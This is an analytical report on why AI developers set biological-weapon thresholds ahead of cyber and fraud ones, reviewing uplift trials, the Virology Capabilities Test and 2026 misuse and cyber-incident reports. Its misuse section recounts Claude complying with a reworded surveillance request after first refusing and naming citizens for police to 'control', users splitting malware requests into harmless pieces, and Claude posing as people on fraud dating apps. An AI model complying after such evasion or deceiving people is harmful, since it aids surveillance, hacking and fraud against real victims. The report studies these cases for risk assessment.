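Good tests take much more work to create than to reuse. For ProtocolQA alone, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to set a human score for comparison. It was still using the test almost a year later, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI had also worked with Gryphon on biological questions and grading rules for GPT-4o, an earlier model, and it describes those used for ChatGPT agent in almost the same words. A developer new to biology can start with tests like these, while one that wants to study large-scale fraud may have to design its own.

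A common threshold is also easier to defend. If a regulator asks why a company set its threshold at a particular level of danger, the company can answer that its competitors chose much the same one. A company that put fraud first would have to justify both that priority and its threshold on its own.

The Frontier Model Forum's papers show how an idea from biology can spread to other subjects. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the help that should worry developers as "specialized knowledge, troubleshooting guidance, or procedural instruction" that makes an attack much easier for someone with little skill. The same phrase appears in its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The idea may suit hacking less well. The Forum acknowledges that its members' cyber thresholds generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to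 do the most harm.

People also carry ideas between organisations. Stephen Turner worked for many years at Signature Science, mostly on US government projects, before returning to the University of Virginia to study AI and biosecurity. One career can't show how common such moves are. His case also shows that people from this network can be critical of its methods, since his *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) examines how far the tests are from measuring real-world danger.

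Specialists from different organisations also meet regularly. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop that the research organisation RAND and NTI held in Paris in February 2025. RAND says about 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions attended. Teran's *Risky Business* describes two NTI working groups with more than 50 members from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations.

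### How similar the frameworks are

In 2025, Anthropic used a collection of frameworks put together by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and found that every leading developer's framework mentioned biological risk. Anthropic called the pattern "striking" because chatbots are generalists and developers could have chosen many other threats.

The Forum's 2025 paper on biological thresholds found closer agreement among its six members. Each had some version of the same rule, which calls for more scrutiny or stronger safeguards if a model would significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. But the details differed:

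| Company | Whom the model would help | What the company compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with basic scientific training, money and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | No baseline stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic technical background | Tools of 2021 |

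Microsoft and Meta also had thresholds for people with more skill. The Forum found full agreement only on the need to measure help for low-skilled attackers. These differences suggest that the companies shared a general idea and then worked out their own rules. We would expect this if they had the same advisers, but also if they had reached similar conclusions from the same evidence.

The convergence also can't explain why biology comes before hacking. The Forum's cybersecurity report found that all six members named advanced cyber threats as a key risk too. It also describes an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds, one for helping novices and one for attacks a model carries out by itself. Shared advice could have led every company to list both dangers without establishing which should get the strictest safeguards first.

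The Forum also came too late to have caused the initial focus on biology, though it may have kept biology prominent. Anthropic began testing its models on biology about six months before the Forum existed. By the time the Forum published its first biology paper, in December 2024, both Anthropic and OpenAI had biological thresholds.

Individual advisers could have had an earlier influence, since outside experts helped Anthropic and OpenAI with their early tests. But a company that hires biosecurity experts has usually already decided to look at biology, so the experts' advice probably affected how developers tested for the danger more than whether they looked for it.

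### Whether the experts agree because they are right

Experts who know one another may still agree because the evidence supports the same conclusion. Specialists in this field also disagree about basic questions, which they probably would not do if they were only repeating a received opinion. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting whose participants broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risk. Some worried mainly that chatbots would give more people the necessary knowledge, while others focused on specialised design tools that could let skilled attackers do more. Anthropic also notes that experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory skill matters.

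However, the people who disagreed had already chosen to work on biology. Someone who thinks the subject gets too much attention is less likely to attend a workshop about it, and the participants weren't there to compare pandemics with fraud or election manipulation.

Shared advice also makes agreement between companies weaker evidence. Suppose n equally reliable judges each estimate a risk, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent judges:

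n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For six companies with a correlation of 0.5, the evidence from their agreement would be equivalent to that of about 1.7 independent companies. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be equivalent to that of four. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but the overlap in advisers, tests and funders suggests that it isn't close to zero.

A blind ranking could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could give specialists in biosecurity, hacking, fraud, elections, public health and insurance the same evidence about what models can do and how much damage past incidents caused, then ask them to rank the dangers without seeing any developer's framework. If most specialists outside biosecurity also put biology first, shared advisers would be a much less convincing explanation. If each group ranked its own subject highest, a developer's priorities would depend heavily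 on which specialists it consulted.

The closest thing to such a test so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, whose participants ranked cyberattacks above deliberate weaponisation. This slightly supports the shared-adviser explanation, but the survey wasn't blind, and its low threshold for a disaster makes it a poor guide to the pandemics that worry developers most. Anthropic and OpenAI could provide more direct evidence by publishing whom they consulted before choosing their first categories and what those people recommended.

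## What the studies of biological uplift found

The argument from expected harm works only if AI models give a would-be attacker real help. The rival explanations don't depend on this, because developers could have put biology first on the advice of officials or experts even if chatbots added nothing to an internet search. Uplift studies are therefore one of the few ways to tell the explanations apart. So far they have found large benefits on written tasks and small, uncertain ones in the laboratory.

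### Early comparisons with the internet

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study with a comparison group, which the MIT classroom exercise lacked. RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack and randomly gave each team either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model. The 45 participants varied widely in their knowledge of biology and language models. According to Peppin and colleagues, the teams with a model did not score significantly higher.

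OpenAI's study had 100 participants, half with doctorates in biology and half students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Studies this small can easily miss a modest effect, so the models may still have helped somewhat. RAND's participants also used public chatbots that refused some of their requests, whereas OpenAI gave some of its participants a research version that refused fewer. Both studies tested only written work, and OpenAI cautioned that "information access alone is insufficient to create a biological threat". A US national commission on biotechnology was less worried than the companies, concluding the same month that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone making a biological weapon.

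### Anthropic's planning trial and laboratory pilot

Anthropic got a clearer result in 2025, when it gave contractors up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people. It lists no such trial for the six other developers it compared, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

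Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models gives average scores of 25% for the control group, 42% for people using Sonnet 4 and 63% for people using Opus 4. The Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, just below the company's threshold of 2.8 times. Every plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic could not be confident that a result so close to the threshold was safely below it, which helps explain why it added safeguards as a precaution.

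With groups this small, the ratio could easily have been different. If the control group had averaged 30%, the gain with Opus 4 would have been only 2.1-fold. The score also reflects points awarded by expert graders rather than a plan's chance of working, and a high-scoring plan can still fail at a single step. Anthropic calls trials like this imperfect proxies because they leave out laboratory skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

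Anthropic had already run a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company found no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. This left little room for Claude to improve performance, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about whether it would help with harder work.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

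Much of the concern about newer models comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. Its questions cover troubleshooting practical problems in virology, and many include images. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026).

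Scores have since risen well above the expert average. On the version of the test Anthropic uses, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, and Anthropic reported 57% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos 5 scored 56% in June and Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September.

Small differences between these models' scores mean little. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% until Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, after which Mythos 5 led by 59% to 55%. Anthropic considers a score notable if it matches the experts' average. All its recent models score far above that level, so the test can no longer help the company rule out danger in a new one.

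A model can score well on the VCT without being much use to a novice. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant facts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out that a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The novice then has to carry out the advice by hand, sometimes over several days.

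The gap between what a model knows and what a novice can get out of it can be tested without a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with models beat those scores on three.

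That effect is much larger than the 2024 studies found. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices probably failed to use some of the information the models could provide. That gap also means that the trial, which did not require the novices to make anything work, partly measured how well the models answer questions, and developers already knew that.

### The largest laboratory trial

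Hong and colleagues' study tested whether models help people do laboratory work. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025 with support from the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. Earlier laboratory trials had been short or had involved at most about ten people. This one had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

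An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of the 153 participants to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals to reach but no instructions.

Three of the five tasks modelled the core steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

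| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| First core task | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% |
| Follow-up task | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without did so. With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed which group had more.

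The other results suggest a slight benefit from AI. The group with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and finished the first core task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI completed that task, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have somewhat lowered novices' chances or more than doubled them, but a much larger effect is unlikely.

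The trial's main weakness is that the tasks were harder than planned. The team had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, which would have meant a success rate of about 12% with AI, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

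A modest gain at each step could still matter in a long project. If AI made success 10% more likely at each of ten independent steps, it would make completing all ten about 2.6 times as likely. The chance of completing all ten might still be very low, though, and a single step where AI didn't help could stop the project.

GovAI's expected-harm estimate of 14,000 deaths a year assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The confidence interval for the trial's main outcome includes success rates with AI of up to about 17%, roughly ten percentage points above the internet group. The assumed effect is therefore about the largest consistent with the data, and the trial used an easier virus. GovAI's scenario looks unlikely for novices with mid-2025 models, although a determined attacker could spend much more than 156 hours on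 the work.

Participants could use models including Claude Opus 4, the first to get Anthropic's strictest safeguards. The trial didn't find that the models significantly helped novices, which had been the company's concern, but it was too small to rule this out.

#### How participants used the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to complete the first core task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Over six weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

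On one of the core tasks, the models often gave wrong technical details. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. The problem was incorrect knowledge rather than poor manual skill, so newer models might do better.

The trial could overstate or understate the danger. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, as an attacker would. But they were beginners who had limited hours, little practice in using AI and models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

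*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this trial and Zhang's, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to ground the debate in evidence. Active Site wants to repeat its trial as models improve. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public, so the best evidence on novices concerns models that developers have since replaced several times.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

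Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready. It also includes tricks that experienced scientists know but never write down. Sceptics argue that the need for tacit knowledge protects against AI-assisted attacks because a chatbot can pass on only what someone can express.

Anthropic disagreed in 2025, partly because the people in its pilot had done so well without an expert to teach them. It hoped the control group in the larger trial would show how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back.

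How much a lack of tacit knowledge holds beginners back seems to depend on the task. More than half of the internet group completed the first core task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Tacit knowledge is therefore not the absolute barrier that some sceptics describe. Only 18% and 12% completed the other two tasks, but some of those failures came from choosing the wrong materials rather than from poor technique, so tacit knowledge is not the only obstacle.

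Even if Anthropic is right that tacit knowledge matters less than people thought, AI doesn't necessarily add much risk. A chatbot adds little if novices can already learn a technique from videos, or if they can't learn it without a teacher beside them. It adds the most when they need information that a model can explain but an internet search can't easily supply. Troubleshooting fits that description, so a high VCT score is worrying even though it proves little.

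### From novices to skilled teams

Since early 2026, Anthropic has become more concerned about trained people making new weapons. In its February Risk Report, it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons. By June, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

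Controlled trials provide less evidence than that change suggests. To test Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the work.

The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people who used Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group with only the internet. But the control group had six members, nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic would have considered only an average below 1.8 notable. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 when it worked alone, so the biologists may have added little.

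In another trial, ten biologists used the same model to plan a catastrophic attack. Graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. More than a dozen specialists also tested Mythos Preview and gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. None gave it a 4, the score for help comparable to that of a world-leading expert.

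Anthropic then revised its threshold for novel weapons. Under the old threshold, a model qualified if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams. The company acknowledged in April that this, read literally, already described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made scientists more productive in general. Under the revised threshold, a model qualifies if it can functionally replace the rare experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. The new test is more precise but also harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it just as its models were arguably meeting the old one.

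The strongest evidence about the new threshold came from a defensive exercise with Mythos 5. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imagined crop disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

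The exercise had no group working without AI, so the graders had to guess how much time it saved. Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, and this time the specialists did slightly better. The graders still couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Both exercises suggest that the model narrows the gap in expertise, but five or six teams are too few to measure by how much.

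Anthropic decided that neither model crossed the threshold. It called the decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models and said it might now be possible to replace world-class experts in a few areas. The models still had trouble producing original ideas, admitting uncertainty and recovering from mistakes. In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR objects that much of the decision depends on human tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts. One of the three chemistry experts gave the model an uplift score of 0, while the other two gave it a 3, so a different choice of experts could have changed the results considerably.

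The experts' ratings also don't explain why developers prioritize biology over chemistry. In June, the chemistry specialists rated Mythos 5's help higher than the median biology specialist did. If developers ranked the two fields by uplift alone, they would give chemical weapons at least as high a priority. Anthropic must put biology first because a biological attack could be so much worse.

#### What the change means for safeguards

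Anthropic added broad biology classifiers to Fable 5 because of the risk from novel weapons, even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold. In August it said Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably still have offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

Classifiers are less suited to stopping those states than to stopping novices. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority. A state programme can also hire its own specialists, so a model may speed up its work more than it adds new abilities. The evidence that models help is now strongest for skilled users,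 who are also best able to disguise a request as ordinary research.

### Peppin and colleagues' critique after two years

Peppin and colleagues based their sceptical 2024 conclusion, published in a peer-reviewed conference paper in 2025, on four studies of information and planning. They complained that the studies were small, that developers had left out details of their methods, and that the contractor Gryphon Scientific had taken part in three of the four.

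Newer results on written work have superseded the early null results. Zhang found a large benefit to novices, and Anthropic's trials found smaller ones on more realistic plans. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and later graded Anthropic's planning trial, so some of the same people may have worked on both the early null results and the later positive one. If so, the change is more likely due to better models than to a contractor's bias towards finding danger.

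Peppin and colleagues' main argument, that help with information may not lead to success at later stages, has held up better. In the Active Site trial, models that could outscore virologists on a written test gave beginners little measurable help in a laboratory. The trial also met many of the standards they had asked for, including a proper control group and realistic conditions.

They recommended paying more attention to specialised biological tools than to general chatbots, partly because researchers had struggled to make general models outperform specialised ones. That distinction has become less useful, because a general model can now do some of the work that once required a specialised tool. On a test of analysing and designing genetic sequences, Mythos Preview's average score was in the top quarter of those of 57 people from the top of the US job market in that field. One of Mythos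 5.1's attempts beat the best human at predicting how sequences would behave.

Nobody has published the study of the whole chain that Peppin and colleagues wanted, and much of it would be unethical to carry out. Developers still have to guess how far help with one stage raises the chance of an attack. The higher of the two expert forecasts for epidemics depended on AI matching top virologists at troubleshooting. AI did so in 2025, but it did not give novices a clear advantage in the laboratory. The more cautious forecast that Parry and colleagues collected is probably a better guide to attacks by novices, though even it assumes a fivefold laboratory benefit, which no trial has found.

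## What recorded misuse shows about the ranking

Uplift studies test what people could do with a model, while records of misuse show what people have tried to do. Developers who rank dangers by their worst outcome put biology first, although no one is known to have used a chatbot to cause an epidemic. If they ranked dangers by the harm already done, they would probably put hacking and fraud first.

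Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) allows some comparison. It describes operations that the company disrupted in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026. The table covers five of those areas. The other two are conventional weapons, with six cases, and unauthorised distillation of Claude, which Anthropic attributes to seven Chinese AI labs.

| Area | Case studies | Who was behind them | Damage Anthropic recorded |
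|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 6 | Suspected state spies, criminals, a lone hacktivist | Break-ins at dozens of organisations; stolen emails, identity records and card details |
| Surveillance | 10 | State security bodies, contractors, spyware vendors | Working surveillance tools and files on dissidents; effects on the targets mostly unknown |
| Influence | 9 | Governments, state media, marketing firms, political groups | Few genuine readers in most cases |
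| Fraud | 1 | A Chinese app studio | At least 25,000 people deceived in two weeks; losses unknown |
| Biological | 5 | Working scientists | None |

The damage from hacking is the best documented. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. A hacktivist working alone broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them connected with European politics, and built a site where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic doesn't estimate the total damage, so these cases can't improve the earlier comparison of expected harm.

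Surveillance may have done more lasting damage. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the system still runs on other models inside the country. In China, Claude refused to write a report for a user linked to the police, but complied when the user reworded the request, and named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". Anthropic can't tell whether the police acted on the advice.

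The influence operations mostly failed to find an audience. Anthropic rated eight of the nine on a six-level scale of reach. The highest rating was level 4, for a Russian operation that broadcast daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic often sees an operation while people are still building it, and it stopped several before they could attract readers, so low reach doesn't show that Claude is bad at propaganda. It found one operation, in Kenya, after a tip from OpenAI about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's platform.

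In the fraud case, the studio ran more than 20 dating apps, and about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude posing as a person. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so a filter that checked one exchange at a time was unlikely to detect the deception.

### Why the number of cases can't give a rate

Nobody thinks that people misuse AI for biology five times as often as for fraud, yet Anthropic published five biological cases and one fraud case. The company says that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A routine scam is neither. The number of published cases in any area is roughly

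published cases = attempts × share detected × share of those published

and outsiders know only the left-hand side. Suppose 10,000 people tried to use Claude for hacking, and Anthropic detected half of them and wrote about 0.12% of those. It would publish six cases. If only 50 people tried to misuse it for biology, and Anthropic again detected half but wrote about one in five, it would publish five. The two areas would look almost equal even though hacking was 200 times as common.

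Anthropic's other figures show how large the gap can be. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It left out banned accounts for which the team lacked enough detail to classify the techniques used. Anthropic hasn't published a similar count for biology.

A larger sample doesn't show whether attacks succeeded either. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on how worrying the case was, and found that the share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

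A company also has its own reasons for choosing which cases to publish. Anthropic uses the biological cases to argue for vetting users and retaining data, and the distillation cases concern its competitors. These interests don't make the accounts false, but another company with the same evidence might have chosen different examples.

### The five biological cases

All five cases involved working scientists. Anthropic says it does "not assert that they intended harm", and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. It couldn't establish whether their purposes were legitimate, because the same research could lead to a treatment or a weapon. The company banned the accounts it identified, but this doesn't mean it found that anyone was making a weapon. The users had reached Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, which breaks its rules whatever the research is for.

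In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a virus. Such research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform later sent more permissive models the questions that Claude would refuse. Its operator regained access within days of being banned, and Claude later helped edit the project's research papers.

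Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about planned experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. The researcher used Anthropic's weakest models because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

The classifiers did not stop the other three. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research into how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, a common step towards a vaccine, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

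The last two researchers used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. Both belonged to state-supported research programmes and described their goals largely in medical terms. One told Claude to keep the identity of some toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic treats this as a warning sign, though a scientist might also want to protect unpublished results.

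Together, the cases are good evidence that scientists at institutions Anthropic worries about want to use Claude for dual-use research. They are not evidence of a planned attack, and Anthropic says they don't show that a biological threat is imminent.

### Whether the cases fit the untrained attacker

Most biological safeguards are meant to stop a model from helping someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. None of the five cases fits that scenario. The users were already scientists, and several seem to have had laboratories and public funding. They are closer to the skilled, well-resourced teams in Anthropic's category for novel weapons, although no proof exists that any of them wanted a weapon. Claude also seems to have helped them more by saving time than by supplying knowledge they could not have found elsewhere.

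However, we can infer little from the absence of novices because of how Anthropic chose its examples. The company regards an openly stated wish to do harm as a sign of an unsophisticated user, and expects its safeguards to stop most such people. It says it reported subtler cases instead. A novice who asked Claude for a weapon and was refused would probably not appear in the report.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. The specialists said the main threat from AI was that it lowers the barrier for less-skilled attackers and states, and 70% thought it already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will within two to three years. The recorded cases neither support nor contradict these views.

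The clearest real examples so far of AI making up for a lack of skill come from hacking, although developers wrote their thresholds for novices mainly with biology in mind. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist did alone what would recently have taken a team. Among the 832 banned accounts, the correlation between a user's assessed technical skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest.

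### What a small number of biological cases could mean

Hardly anyone may be trying to use Claude for a biological attack. Suppose one person a year made a serious attempt and Anthropic caught half of these attempts. The chance of catching nobody in nine months would be about 69%. We would therefore expect a record with no clear attempts if attempts were rare, but even one a year would be alarming if it had any real chance of success.

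The safeguards may also be working. The classifiers blocked the first grant application and kept the second researcher on weak models, so they evidently stop some requests in the areas they cover. But they may only have moved part of the danger elsewhere, since the first platform could turn to a rival's model. A drop in cases at one company therefore can't show that fewer people are getting help overall.

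The report gives some reason to take the third possibility, poor detection, seriously. The research on venoms and toxins went largely unimpeded because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop scientists working on new compounds. Some users also reached Claude through services that don't retain conversations, which leaves investigators little to examine. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

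That search covered only certain institutions. A lone attacker in the United States or Europe with an ordinary account would not have broken the location rules, so investigators would have had one less reason to examine the account.

All three explanations are probably partly true, and the published cases can't show how much each contributes. Anthropic could narrow this down by paying testers to pose as attackers on ordinary accounts without telling its investigators. If the investigators caught 10 of 50 testers, finding few real cases would be much less reassuring than if they caught 45. The company could also publish how many blocked biology requests its staff reviewed and how many they judged suspicious.

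### What a large number of cyber cases could mean

The record of hacking is just as ambiguous. A large number of cases could mean that the safeguards are weak, or that there are many hackers and even good safeguards miss some.

There is some evidence of weakness in the safeguards. An Iranian user developed malware through free Claude accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did worse when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, and says their safeguards greatly reduce what an attacker can do with them. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the public could use Fable for only about two of the nine months and Mythos was never open to everyone.

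The number of attackers matters too. Cybercrime was common before chatbots, and Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. Criminals mostly used stolen passwords, unpatched software and deceptive emails, as before, but AI let them work faster and target more victims. Some of these attacks would have happened without Claude, but a case report, unlike an uplift study, has no control group to show how many.

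#### The rise in autumn 2026

Official reports from the autumn cover more than one company's users. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, using either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these tools.

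This is strong evidence that AI is making hacking easier, but weaker evidence that the leading developers have poor safeguards. A filter on Claude or ChatGPT can't stop someone who runs an open model, although better account checks might reduce illegal resale. The NCSC also said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary security measures would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

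A national agency can take time to recognise a trend. On 3 November, the chief executive of one such agency warned that the number of incidents could soon reach an unprecedented level. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) noted that experts were seeing a surge in newly discovered software flaws but not yet a matching rise in attacks that used them. Three weeks later, the agency dated the increase in AI-assisted attacks to September.

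The jump was sharper in Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first half of October, compared with 303 in the whole of September (Xinhua, *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April*, 2026). The daily rate therefore rose about fivefold. The headline's total of 260 million is roughly twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once.

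It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says AI tools powered many of the attacks, while Xinhua doesn't mention AI as a cause. The regulator's figures count reports from companies, some of which may have found older break-ins only after the news led them to check. The figures also don't identify the AI models the attackers used, so they can't show whose safeguards failed.

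### Harm already seen or the worst possible harm

The strongest argument for basing the ranking on recorded misuse is that this misuse has already harmed people. Hackers stole some people's data and fake partners deceived others while developers tested for a biological attack that has not happened. Developers can also learn from recurring harms by changing a safeguard and checking whether fewer attacks succeed.

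That approach works badly for a pandemic, because the first recorded case could be the catastrophe. The lack of biological damage so far is therefore a poor reason to remove the safeguards, though it is a somewhat better reason to question how much more effort biology should get than hacking or surveillance, where extra safeguards might prevent some of the harm people are already doing.

One weakness of ranking threats by their worst outcome is that almost any record of misuse can seem to confirm the ranking. Anthropic could take biological cases as evidence that the danger is real, and an absence of cases as evidence that its safeguards work. A developer could avoid this by deciding in advance what evidence would lower biology's priority. For example, it might relax some filters if investigators reliably caught undercover testers but found no serious attempts over several years, and if laboratory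 trials of new models continued to show little benefit to novices. Anthropic's policy specifies which model capabilities trigger stronger safeguards, but not what record of misuse should change the order of its priorities.

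## What the growth of cyber safeguards in 2026 says about each explanation

At the start of 2026, OpenAI's framework had required misuse safeguards only for biology and chemistry, and Anthropic's policy set misuse thresholds only for weapons. By September, OpenAI rated its newest model as more dangerous in hacking than in biology, and both companies were restricting access to their models' strongest hacking skills. The year is a useful test of the five explanations because they give different reasons why cyber safeguards should catch up, and some imply that this should have happened earlier.

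### From precaution to a Critical rating

OpenAI anticipated the change. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. TechInformed reported that OpenAI's scores on these exercises rose within a few months from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The company started planning as if each new model might reach the High capability level in cybersecurity.

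On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold and was acting as a precaution, the same reason it had given for its first High rating in biology. The new safeguards included automated monitoring and threat intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence and began a pilot of trusted access for security work, which *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* calls an "identity and trust-based framework".

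Anthropic went further on 7 April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

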